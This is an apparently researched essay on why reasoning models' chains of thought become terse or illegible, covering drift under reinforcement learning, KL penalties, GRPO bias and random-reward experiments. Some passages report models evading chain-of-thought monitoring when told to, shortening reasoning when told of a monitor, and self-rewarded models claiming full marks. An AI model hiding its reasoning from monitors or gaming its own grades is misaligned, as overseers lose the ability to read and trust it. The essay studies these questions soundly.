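1a3orn tested the idea of a more efficient language in a later post, *The unintelligibility is ours*, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote more and more tersely as it worked through them, dropping verbs and shortening the animals' names. The shorthand did not save tokens, though it looked like compression and DeepSeek had trained the model with a length penalty. "Dg" takes two tokens, for example, while "Dog" takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

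Token frequencies are also evidence against compression. If a model packed more information into each token, its choice of tokens should become more varied. But for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chain of thought from the model trained by reinforcement learning has about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than the ordinary chat version's output. This evidence is weak because text written for users contains stylistic variety that a private chain of thought can omit.

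1a3orn concluded that the shorthand imitates notes people write while solving problems. One especially strong piece of evidence is that models sometimes insert a Chinese phrase containing a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text. At least some odd writing in chains of thought therefore comes from the text that models were first trained on, and reward need not have created it.

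There is better evidence of changing language in o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of the model saved at different points in reinforcement learning. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more frequent, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model from outside the task. Noticing this change took extensive manual reading. It is consistent with either drift or a more efficient language, and it is hard to tell which without a deletion test.

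1a3orn proposed a different test for drift. If the new language is no better than English, requiring English should not reduce performance. DeepSeek reported that rewarding its R1 model for sticking to one language slightly reduced performance, which suggests that drift was not the whole explanation. But performance might also have dropped because the reward ruled out the kind of useful shorthand that bilingual people use.

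The evidence for deliberate obfuscation is weak. In o3's chains of thought on science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in ordinary human text. In alignment tests, it was 6,943 times as common. A model trying to hide its thoughts should have used such words more in the alignment tests, where it had more reason to expect scrutiny.

Another argument against obfuscation was that models had little control over their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 percent of the time. This argument has weakened. According to Forkast, a news site, OpenAI's measure of such control rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

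OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could evade monitoring when testers told it to, but that OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a finding from the model's system card, the report on its safety tests, that just telling the model about a monitor could make it write a disproportionately short chain of thought. Shortening the chain of thought would reveal less, but it would not produce strange words.

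In an earlier OpenAI system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), the testing organization Apollo Research reported that 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, as one would expect if the model were using them for their ordinary meaning. They were also more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which fits better with conflicting routines or a harmless by-product. Apollo compared finished models, so the increase does not show that the habit grew within one training run.

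### What happens when the strange text is removed

The largest study of such text is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by Jozdien. It covered 14 models and used the language model GPT-4o to grade how legible each chain of thought was. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, three open models from Chinese companies, often wrote nonsense phrases, random words and stray foreign characters before giving coherent answers. Claude models were much more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and all of them wrote less legibly on harder questions.

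In the deletion test, Jozdien cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made the model answer from what remained, and accuracy fell by 53 percent. Taken at face value, that is far more than the spandrel hypothesis predicts. But the cut also removes any sound steps mixed in with the nonsense or coming after it, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the strange words.

The results for R1 later turned out to have a more serious problem. Most researchers run open models through hosting companies, and a badly configured server can make a model produce nonsense. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different host. The test used 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each, and higher scores meant less legible text.

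| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new host, no chain of thought scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that was meaningfully illegible. On the questions that had produced the worst nonsense, R1's answers were wrong 78 percent of the time with the original host and 48 percent with the new one. R1's nonsense therefore seems to have come mostly from a faulty server rather than from anything the model learned. Another researcher also reported trouble reproducing the nonsense.

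Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the study lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but defended the finding that models get some use from illegible text. Such text might be worse than legible reasoning but better than no reasoning. The comparison of hosts does not rule this out, because it never removed only the nonsense. Nostalgebraist suspected the nonsense was useless even by that standard, but called this a hunch.

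The strange words in o3 did not come from a faulty server, but reward may not have produced the strangest of them. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Bronson Schoen reported that the extreme repetition of words like "disclaim" came almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the reinforcement learning that improved the model's abilities. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. Before the safety training, o3's language had changed in meaning but did not have such extreme repetition. If Schoen is right, the passages that most resemble spandrels are poor evidence that rewarding lucky attempts creates spandrels.

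Meta's researchers saw the clearest case of reward spreading useless text while training Code World Model, a programming model. Gibberish usually lowered reward and became rarer early on, but it could increase again later, when some attempts that contained it succeeded and training reinforced them. The effect was strongest in long software tasks, where an attempt can run to 128 turns and a single reward at the end covers all of them. Schoen pointed out this observation in a comment on 1a3orn's typology.

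To stop the gibberish, Meta excluded from training any attempt containing a token that was rare in general and had less than about a one in 950,000 chance of appearing at that point. The gibberish then stopped increasing, so reinforcing those attempts had probably caused the growth. Meta did not report how common the gibberish became, or whether deleting it from an attempt would have changed the result.

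The early decline in gibberish that Meta observed fits the wash-out argument if the gibberish lowered reward. The later increase doesn't fit, because a habit that lowers reward should keep declining if updates are unbiased and the model keeps sampling. Either the gibberish had stopped lowering reward by then, or something other than the average update was driving the increase. Meta also found that reinforcement learning failed to remove some plainly harmful habits, such as making mistakes when editing files, and it filtered examples with hand-written rules to reduce them.

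It is hard to know how common such cases are. One commenter who had read chains of thought from many companies' models had seen none as strange as o3's, even from models that had probably had much more reinforcement learning. If useless text hardened into habit easily, we would expect to see more of it. Schoen objected that companies may have trained their models to write legibly, and few of them disclose whether they do. Mild habits, such as an extra "okay", would also be easy to miss in text that otherwise reads well.

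### Accidents that become useful

The main objection to treating odd text as an accident is that it may help the model in ways that are hard to see. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so even a meaningless token gives it another round of computation before it answers. Repeating a word could also steer the model toward a certain kind of reasoning. One commenter on 1a3orn's post described silently chanting "math math math" when trying to think about mathematics.

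The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that writing out reasoning improves a model's results, but that the text may not accurately describe what happens inside the model. A passage can therefore make no sense as an explanation and still raise the chance of a right answer.

Because text that helps in this way is useful, its survival doesn't show whether accidental habits last. But the text may have started as an accident. 1a3orn suggests that strange words could begin as spandrels, spread further because they happen to clear the context, and eventually become part of how the model reasons. Jozdien holds a similar view, calling the tokens "vestigially useful", and expects that removing them would make a model slightly worse.

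A model can also come to depend on a habit by practicing with it. Suppose luck has raised the rate of the repeated "okay" to 95 percent. From then on, 19 out of 20 episodes train the model to solve problems that follow a repeated "okay", and it gets little practice at solving them without one. If it then solves 52 percent of problems with the word and 50 percent without, the word is no longer neutral. The average update now raises the word's logit by 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.001 per episode, which is small but consistently favors the habit. If luck had made the word rare instead, the model would have had more practice without it, and the average update might have lowered the logit. Early accidents could then determine which habit the model ends up with, as the first few draws do in Pólya's urn.

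This also makes deletion tests harder to interpret. A trained model may do worse without a strange passage because the passage was helping, or because the model has rarely had to continue without one. Jozdien acknowledged that these explanations are hard to separate. More training with the passage removed could help distinguish them, since the model should recover quickly if it only lacked practice, but not if it lost useful computation.

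The loan model shows why the difference matters less for whether a habit stays. Biddulph thought accuracy fell without reasoning because the format was unfamiliar, but a model that skipped its reasoning during training would have faced the same format. It would have earned an average of about 1.5 to 1.6 points for correctness instead of nearly 2, so the update would have made skipping less likely. Even if the reasoning had no other value, the model's lack of practice at answering without it would have been enough to keep it in place.

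## Whether an average of zero brings a single run back

For a neutral behavior, the average update is zero, taken over everything that might happen next from the model's current state. Suppose a lucky success has just raised the rate of the repeated "okay" from 20 percent to 27. The next update still averages zero at 27 percent, so nothing in later training pulls the rate back down. Another coincidence could lower the rate or raise it further.

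Coin tosses work the same way. Someone who is ten heads ahead will, on average, still be ten ahead after another thousand tosses. The share of heads approaches one half only because a lead of ten becomes small compared with the number of tosses. With a fixed learning rate, the logit behaves like the lead, not the share, because it is the sum of all the updates so far.

Random drift is this kind of change, caused by sampling noise rather than any difference in reward. It can end in fixation, where the behavior always occurs or never does.

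### Flat reward has many resting points

The convergence theorems behind the wash-out argument show that a process with small enough steps ends up where its average update is zero. A neutral behavior's average update is zero at 20 percent, 27 percent and 100 percent, so the theorems don't determine which one a run will reach.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a model's written reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without its expected reward ever falling. Training a model to imitate example text puts a fixed limit on this movement, because text unlike the examples raises the training loss. The proof shows that correctness-only reward permits drift, which Sullivan and Koller distinguish from causing it. It doesn't show that a model will drift, or how fast.

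The outcome of a single run depends on the noise as well as the average. The simplest rule that mathematicians have fully analyzed in this way is linear reward-inaction, which adjusts the probability p directly.

### One run in ten

After an episode with reward R, linear reward-inaction changes p by

αR(1 − p) if the behavior occurred, and −αRp if it did not.

An episode with no reward changes nothing. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, explain the rule with an investment fund. Two traders each manage a share of the money. Every day the owners pick one trader at random, with probability equal to that trader's share, and check the day's results. If they were outstanding, the trader receives a fraction α of the money the other one manages. Otherwise no money moves.

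The owners hope the fund will go to the better trader, but suppose the two are equally good and each has an outstanding day half the time. The first trader starts with 10 percent of the fund. With α = 0.01, an outstanding day for the first trader raises that share by 0.9 percentage points, and one for the second lowers it by 0.1. The owners check the second trader nine times as often, so the expected change in the first trader's share is zero.

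Even so, Lamberton and colleagues prove that with a constant α one trader always ends up with everything, so the share goes to 0 or 1. Its average over all possible histories stays at 10 percent, so one history in ten must end at 1. In general, the probability of ending at 1 equals the starting share.

For an agent trained with this rule, a neutral habit that starts at 10 percent would therefore become permanent in one run out of ten and vanish in the other nine. The habit's average rate across many runs would be 10 percent at both the start and the end, although each run would end at either 0 or 100 percent.

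Most rare neutral habits wash out, but an accidental reinforcement has a lasting effect on the odds. If one lucky success raises p from 0.1 to 0.109, the chance that the habit will become permanent rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent. An agent also has many possible habits, so some should become permanent. If it starts with 1,000 unrelated neutral quirks, each at a rate of 1 percent, it should keep about ten of them for good.

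The pace at which runs fix can be calculated from the product p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero once the behavior has fixed. In each episode, the product's expected value shrinks by a factor of 1 − α²q, where q is the chance of a reward. With α = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the factor is 0.99995, so the expected value halves in about 14,000 episodes. By then the rate in a typical run is about 21 percentage points from where it started, compared with 7 points after the first 1,000 episodes.

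Shrinking the learning rate over time prevents fixation if the steps shrink fast enough, but it doesn't undo the effects of early luck. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, Lamberton and colleagues' results imply that p settles at a random value strictly between 0 and 1. For a habit that starts at 10 percent, again with coin-flip rewards, the standard deviation of that value is about 16 percentage points.

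Pólya's urn, in which each draw adds a ball of the color drawn, is a special case of the same rule, with every draw rewarded and the step size equal to one over the number of balls. The early draws matter less when the urn starts with more balls. A result in Pemantle's survey implies that urns starting with one red ball and nine black ones end with shares of red that vary by about 9 percentage points from urn to urn. With 10 red and 90 black at the start, the shares vary by 3 points. The survey also shows that, given the share at which an urn finally settles, its draws look exactly like independent tosses of a coin with that bias, so one can't tell from the sequence of colors that luck determined the share.

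### How large a cost has to be

If the behavior lowers expected reward by a small amount c, then under linear reward-inaction the average change in p is −αcp(1 − p) per episode, and the variance of the change is about α²E[R²]p(1 − p), where E[R²] is the average squared reward. The ratio of the average change to the variance determines whether the lower reward or the noise has more influence on p.

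The standard way to calculate this is the diffusion approximation, which replaces the many small jumps with continuous random motion. Let u(p) be the probability that a habit now at rate p will eventually become permanent. One more episode cannot change this probability on average, which gives the equation

½α²E[R²]p(1 − p)u″ − αcp(1 − p)u′ = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels. With u = 0 at p = 0 and u = 1 at p = 1, the solution is

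u(p) = (e^(κp) − 1)/(e^κ − 1), where κ = 2c/(αE[R²])

The table gives the results for a habit that starts at 10 percent in an agent that succeeds about half the time.

| Cost to expected reward | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 9.8% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.9% | negligible |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | negligible | negligible |

At α = 0.01, a habit that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point is nearly as likely to stick as one that doesn't lower it at all. A habit that lowers accuracy by a full point, like the slightly harmful "okay", sticks in fewer than one run in a hundred, and one that lowers it by five points practically never does. The change happens where κ is about 1, which here means an accuracy loss of 0.0025, or a quarter of a point. Drift decides the outcome when the loss is smaller than that, but the wash-out argument works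 well for larger losses.

The threshold is proportional to the learning rate, so what counts as "slightly harmful" changes with it. A one-point penalty nearly always removes a habit at α = 0.01 but barely changes its chance of persisting at α = 0.1.

Drift also destroys useful behavior. If a behavior at 10 percent raises expected reward by 0.01, the same formula with the sign of c reversed gives it a 34 percent chance of becoming permanent at α = 0.01, so about two runs in three would lose it.

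The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits Narendra and Thathachar (1974) with showing that a small enough α makes settling on the worse option as unlikely as one wants. Lamberton and colleagues give an explicit bound that does not depend on the diffusion approximation. For the habit with a one-point disadvantage at α = 0.01, the bound on the chance of settling on the worse option is about 11 percent. The approximation's estimate of 0.9 percent is well below this, but the bound is too loose to be a strong check on it.

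They also explain why the ODE method, which follows only the average update, misses these failures. The average path always leads to the better option. Always choosing the worse option is an unstable resting point, like a pencil balanced on its tip, and in most such systems noise knocks the process off it. Here, the noise disappears at that point because an agent that always does the same thing produces no variation. Lamberton and colleagues call this a "noiseless trap".

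The formula for u(p) has the same form as one Motoo Kimura derived in 1962 for the chance that a mutation will spread through a whole population. In Kimura's version, κ is four times the population size multiplied by the mutation's disadvantage, so a small learning rate corresponds to a large population. With coin-flip rewards, α = 0.01 corresponds to a population of about 100. In a population that small, chance can easily spread a mildly harmful mutation to every member, which almost never happens in a population of millions.

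### Extremes that are sticky but not final

Companies don't train language models with linear reward-inaction. REINFORCE and GRPO adjust logits, and this changes how drift ends.

Under REINFORCE, each change to a neutral behavior's logit has a variance of α²σ²p(1 − p), where σ² is the variance of the reward around the baseline. As the behavior's rate p approaches 0 or 1, the logit updates become smaller and the same change in the logit moves p less, so p drifts more slowly. The next table shows roughly how many episodes the logit needs to drift by 1, with α = 0.1, coin-flip rewards and a baseline of 0.5. The estimates hold the variance of the updates fixed at its value for each starting rate.

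| Rate of the behavior | Episodes for the logit to drift by about 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 |
| 90% | 4,400 |
| 99% | 40,000 |
| 99.9% | 400,000 |

A habit that has drifted to 99.9 percent can stay there for a very long time, but not forever. A sum of random steps with average zero and limited size either settles at some finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The logit can't settle, because some noise remains at every finite value. So in a run that never ended, a neutral habit would keep alternating between nearly certain and nearly absent. The time it takes to return from an extreme varies so much that its average is infinite.

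In this setting, "hardened" describes how long a habit lasts compared with the length of the run. Someone who inspects the model after a fixed number of episodes might find a habit at 99.9 percent and be unable to tell that it would eventually go away.

Costs work differently too. Linear reward-inaction can lock in a harmful habit for good. Under the logit rule, such a habit eventually vanishes, as the bandit proofs showed, but drift can give it a long detour first. Because the push from the cost and the variance of the noise both contain the factor p(1 − p), it cancels again, and the diffusion approximation gives a simple answer. The chance that the logit ever climbs by an amount L is

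e^(−2cL/(ασ²))

To go from 10 percent to 90 percent, a habit's log-odds must rise by 4.4. With coin-flip rewards and α = 0.01, a habit that lowers reward by 0.001 eventually rises that far in about 3 percent of runs, and one that lowers it by 0.01 essentially never does. At α = 0.1, the habit that lowers reward by 0.01 does so in about 3 percent of runs. A neutral habit is certain to rise that far eventually, though at α = 0.01 this would typically take millions of episodes.

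All of these calculations treat the behavior as one choice that shares no parameters with any other. They also assume plain REINFORCE with one episode per update. Larger batches would produce less drift over the same number of episodes.

### The KL penalty as a restoring pull

However, many training methods do pull a model back by penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

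For a single yes-or-no choice, the penalty changes the logit by an average of

−αβp(1 − p)(θ − θ_ref)

where θ_ref is the logit in the reference model. The change is negative if the behavior has become more common than it was in the reference model and positive if it has become rarer, so a neutral habit finally has a rate to return to. Friedman's urn, in which every draw also adds some balls of the other color, always comes back to one half for a similar reason.

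Comparing this expression with the average update for a harmful behavior shows that the penalty acts like a reduction in reward of β(θ − θ_ref), which grows as the habit moves away from its original rate. For a habit that has risen from 10 percent to 90 percent, with β = 0.001, the reduction is 0.0044. This is a bit less than half the reduction for the slightly harmful "okay", and can be enough to matter at a small learning rate.

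Under the plain policy gradient, the factor p(1 − p) makes the pull on the logit weak when p is near 0 or 1, where a hardened habit would be. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a version that uses the natural gradient, which rescales each update by how much it changes the model's probabilities. In that version, the logit's distance from the reference shrinks at the same relative rate wherever the logit is.

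A limit on the total penalty also matters. The usual form of the KL divergence penalizes a model for doing things that the reference model rarely does, but penalizes it little for dropping things that the reference model often does. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing this kind of training, points out that a model can therefore collapse onto a few of its original ways of answering without a high penalty. In the example, if the habit's probability rises from 10 percent to 100 percent, the divergence is 2.3. With β = 0.001, that subtracts 0.0023 from the expected reward, however long the habit lasts. If the probability falls from 10 percent to zero, the penalty subtracts about 0.0001.

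The penalty pulls a behavior's rate toward the reference model's rate, which need not be zero. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology of strange reasoning doubted that language would drift at random, because the penalty holds a model near its starting point. The commenter also described a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets after landing because its starting policy fired them at random. The commenter gave no data, but the mechanism is sound. A penalty that undoes accidental reinforcement also preserves any useless behavior the model started with.

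How much this helps in practice depends on whether developers use it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls KL penalties ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models and lists language drift among the problems they are meant to reduce. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent works that argue for removing the penalty because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. *AGPO* (2026) compared three values of β, the penalty's weight, on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. Setting β to zero gave the best or equal best score on every measure, though the gains over β = 0.001 were mostly less than two percentage points. Long training without the penalty led to a noticeable decline.

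Sullivan and Koller prove that for every cap on how far a model may move from human language, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward. But they include the final answer when measuring that movement, so a model that only becomes more certain of the right answer counts as having moved. The theorem gives developers a reason to loosen a penalty, but it doesn't show that odd wording earns reward.

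Even a run that keeps the penalty may change the reference. *Scaling Up RL* found that the penalty could dominate the objective as training went on and stall further learning, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. *ARMOR* uses the best model so far as the reference and describes this as typical of long training runs. Either way, the penalty then helps preserve whatever habits the model has picked up. If the repeated "okay" has drifted from 20 percent to 35 percent when the reference is replaced, the penalty then pulls it toward 35 percent.

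### Evidence from separate runs

If drift matters in practice, neutral behaviors should wander during a run, and runs that differ only in their random numbers should end up with different habits. Researchers have looked for both effects, but none of their experiments isolates a behavior known to be neutral.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured the wandering most directly. They start from another result in evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that one can read off a response, such as whether it repeats a word, the equation reduces to

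change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait a response has, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the update favors responses with the trait. A trait unrelated to reward has a covariance of zero on average, but the covariance from any one batch will be slightly above or below zero, and these deviations accumulate as drift.

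They tested the equation on internal features of a two-billion-parameter language model as it learned to solve grade-school math problems through GRPO. They chose five features that initially correlated with right answers, five that initially correlated with wrong answers, and five controls that had almost no correlation with reward. The first group generally became stronger and the second weaker, mostly within the first five updates. The controls stayed close to their initial levels overall, though some moved for a while and came back.

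This is evidence against the idea that everything neutral drifts quickly, at least over the 20 updates in each of the three runs. It is weaker evidence about longer training, since drift accumulates. The runs also included a small KL penalty toward the original model, which would have helped keep the controls from moving. The other ten features moved in a consistent direction because they were correlated with reward, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking, so not every unrewarded change should be called drift.

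Sullivan and Koller compared whole training runs of three small base models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on the same kind of mathematics problems. Each model had five runs with reinforcement learning and five with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they gave other models part of it, without the question, and had them guess which answer it was leading to.

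Llama and Gemma produced reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. This held whether the readers were three ordinary chat models or the other four runs of the same model with the same training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction. If all five Llama runs had moved toward one new way of writing, they should have been able to follow each other's reasoning well.

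Qwen showed no such drift. Its reasoning was as readable after reinforcement learning as after fine-tuning, and its five runs became better at interpreting each other's reasoning. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and Sullivan and Koller think that language drifts as a side effect of learning new behavior.

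The reward in these runs depended only on the answer and favored no particular style, so the result is more relevant to drift than most. But the new wording may not have been neutral, because different runs could have found different ways of writing that each helped with the problems. Part of the gap could also reflect reasoning that had become less clear to every reader. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their wording never became as strange as the passages from OpenAI's o3.

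The most striking divergence comes from an experiment where the model set its own reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model rated that answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and GRPO used the rating as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times, 30 with each of two wordings of the rating request. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

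All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some professed human-like feelings or love for the universe, one kind wrote hyphenated word salad, and another became a Party loyalist. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the identities it gave ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Some models learned to write in their answers that they deserved full marks.

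Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and many of the trained models tended to say yes to any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious. The divergence is still hard to dispute, because the 30 runs in each group differed only by chance and ended up very different.

They didn't get there by neutral drift, however, because training a model on its own ratings changes how it rates later outputs. If a run happens to favor cosmic language early on, and the model then rates such language more highly, later updates push in the same direction with an average well above zero, as in the feedback of Pólya's urn. An arithmetic checker, by contrast, doesn't start rewarding the word "okay" because the model has started to repeat it. The 60 runs show how far small accidents can go when the reward shifts to favor them, but under a fixed reward, noise alone would have to carry them.

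## Whether the algorithms in use really average to zero

REINFORCE updates average to zero for a neutral behavior, but companies mostly train language models with modified versions, such as PPO and GRPO. The modifications make training faster and more stable. If they also push neutral behaviors in a consistent direction, some habits could spread steadily without increasing reward.

Researchers can test an algorithm for bias by awarding 1 or 0 with equal probability after each attempt, whatever the model wrote. Every policy then earns 0.5 on average, so every behavior is neutral and the true gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, who used this test in 2025 to compare algorithms, point out that an unbiased method should produce a flat training curve when averaged over runs with different random seeds. A single run can still drift, so drift in one run is weak evidence of bias.

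Even when training uses real rewards, the checker's verdict is random with respect to a habit like repeating "okay" if the habit has no effect on whether an answer is right. A bias that appears under random rewards should therefore affect neutral habits in ordinary training too, although its size may differ because real rewards also change the rest of the model.

### How PPO and GRPO change the update

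Generating attempts is slow, so PPO and GRPO often make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the model's probabilities differ from those of the version that generated the attempts. To correct for this, both methods multiply each token's advantage A by a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The ratio starts at 1 and becomes 1.2 if the token's probability rises from 10 to 12 percent.

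Clipping limits the effect of this ratio. For each token, the training objective is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it, and ε is often 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the token contributes nothing more to the update once its ratio passes 1.2. When the advantage is negative, it stops contributing once the ratio falls below 0.8.

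These limits are proportional to the token's probability, so they affect common and rare choices differently. Suppose the model has come to repeat "okay" in 90 percent of episodes. The table shows how much one attempt can change the habit before clipping stops it.

| Attempt | Rate at which clipping stops the change | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Word repeated, positive advantage | No limit | No limit |
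| Word repeated, negative advantage | 72% | −1.25 |
| No repeat, positive advantage | 88% | −0.20 |
| No repeat, negative advantage | 92% | +0.25 |

The first row has no limit because 1.2 times 90 percent is more than 100 percent. The habit has more room to become common than to become rare, whether or not the model repeats the word. Real updates seldom move a probability this far, and clipping has no effect on updates that stay within the limits.

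Until clipping takes effect, reusing a batch has the opposite tendency and slightly favors the rarer choice. In the same example, if the first update lowers the habit's rate to 88 percent, a second update from the same group of attempts changes the logit by 17 percent more than the first did. If the first update raises the rate to 92 percent, the second changes the logit by 18 percent less.

Developers could avoid both effects by making only one update per batch, since the ratio is then always 1, but they would need more attempts. Dropping clipping while still reusing batches is risky. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports experiments in which plain REINFORCE collapsed while versions with clipping kept learning.

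GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 attempts with a single success, the division raises the success's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that this gives successes more weight on problems the model usually fails, and failures more weight on problems it usually solves.

If a habit makes no difference on any problem, this division doesn't bias the first update, because it rescales attempts with and without the habit equally. It can bias the update if the habit helps on some problems and hurts equally on others. Suppose a habit raises the success rate by one percentage point on hard problems, which the model solves 10 percent of the time, and lowers it by one point on an equal number of problems that the model solves half the time. The standard deviations are about 0.3 and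 0.5, so GRPO multiplies the gain by 3.3 and the loss by 2. The habit would spread even though the model solves no more problems with it than without it.

GRPO's baseline includes the reward of the attempt being evaluated, which violates Williams's condition for an unbiased update. This smaller departure is harmless because, in a group of 16, it only shrinks the average update by one-sixteenth, so an average of zero stays at zero.

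### Training on coin tosses

In the best-known experiment with random rewards, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, and rewarded half of its attempts at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

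Even if most of the rewarded answers were right, that would not explain why random rewards helped. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are too, and the effects cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues found that the model wrote Python code more often during training on random rewards. The share of its answers with code was 65 percent before training and rose as high as 95.6 percent during it. The model could not run the code and had to guess the output. Even so, before training it was right in 60.9 percent of the answers with code and 28 percent of those without.

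Writing code helped solve the problems but had no effect on the reward, so it was a neutral behavior in this experiment. Its logit still rose by about 2.5, and the habit nearly hardened. The model already wrote code most of the time before this training, so the experiment is better evidence about what happens to a common habit than about how a rare one becomes common.

Random drift might produce such a rise in one run. But Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding 70, 30 and 0.1 percent of attempts, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points at every setting, though at different speeds. If each of the four settings had been equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, the chance of all four raising it would have been 1 in 16. This makes a consistent bias more likely than drift alone, but four runs are very few.

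Other models mostly did not improve when trained on random rewards. Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse, and most of them never wrote code. Training that amplifies whatever a model already does would help only models whose common habits happen to be useful.

Prompting alone also produced part of Qwen's gain. When Shao and colleagues made the original model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4 percent. In a related criticism of several papers, including Shao's, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original with a better prompt. The prompting result weakens the claim that Qwen learned to reason better, but it doesn't explain why code became more common in its answers.

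Oertell and colleagues trained the same model with four different algorithms, two of which follow the true gradient closely. One of these, RLOO, is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other attempts in the group as the baseline. The other, REBEL, takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model until the relative change in their probabilities matches the difference in their rewards. With both methods, random rewards left the model's performance on mathematics problems about the same, and real rewards improved it.

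PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably under random rewards, in either direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. These methods could be making larger random changes without a consistent bias. To check, Oertell and colleagues removed the language model and gave each algorithm a choice between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE showed no preference, but GRPO favored whichever option was more likely at the start.

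This result is the most direct evidence that GRPO can favor a common neutral habit, because a choice between two equal options involves no mathematics, memorized answers or prompt format that could explain it. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in a language model, where each update changes thousands of choices at once. Clipping is a more likely cause than dividing by the standard deviation, which cannot by itself make the first update favor one of two equal options.

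The latest work shows how much the outcome depends on luck and on the model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its original training. They trained both on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times for each of two sets of attempts.

| Source of attempts | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
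|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57% |

The run that reached 80 percent gained 66.5 points, while the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Most of those runs must therefore have gained little or lost accuracy, which looks more like drift than a steady push.

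An unbiased algorithm could produce even the average gain. A model that starts at 13.5 percent can gain far more than it can lose. If random changes were equally likely to raise or lower the logit of its accuracy by 2, it would end at 54 or 2 percent, for an average of 28. This asymmetry can't explain the rise in Qwen's code habit, which started at 65 percent, because drift from a high starting rate would lower the average.

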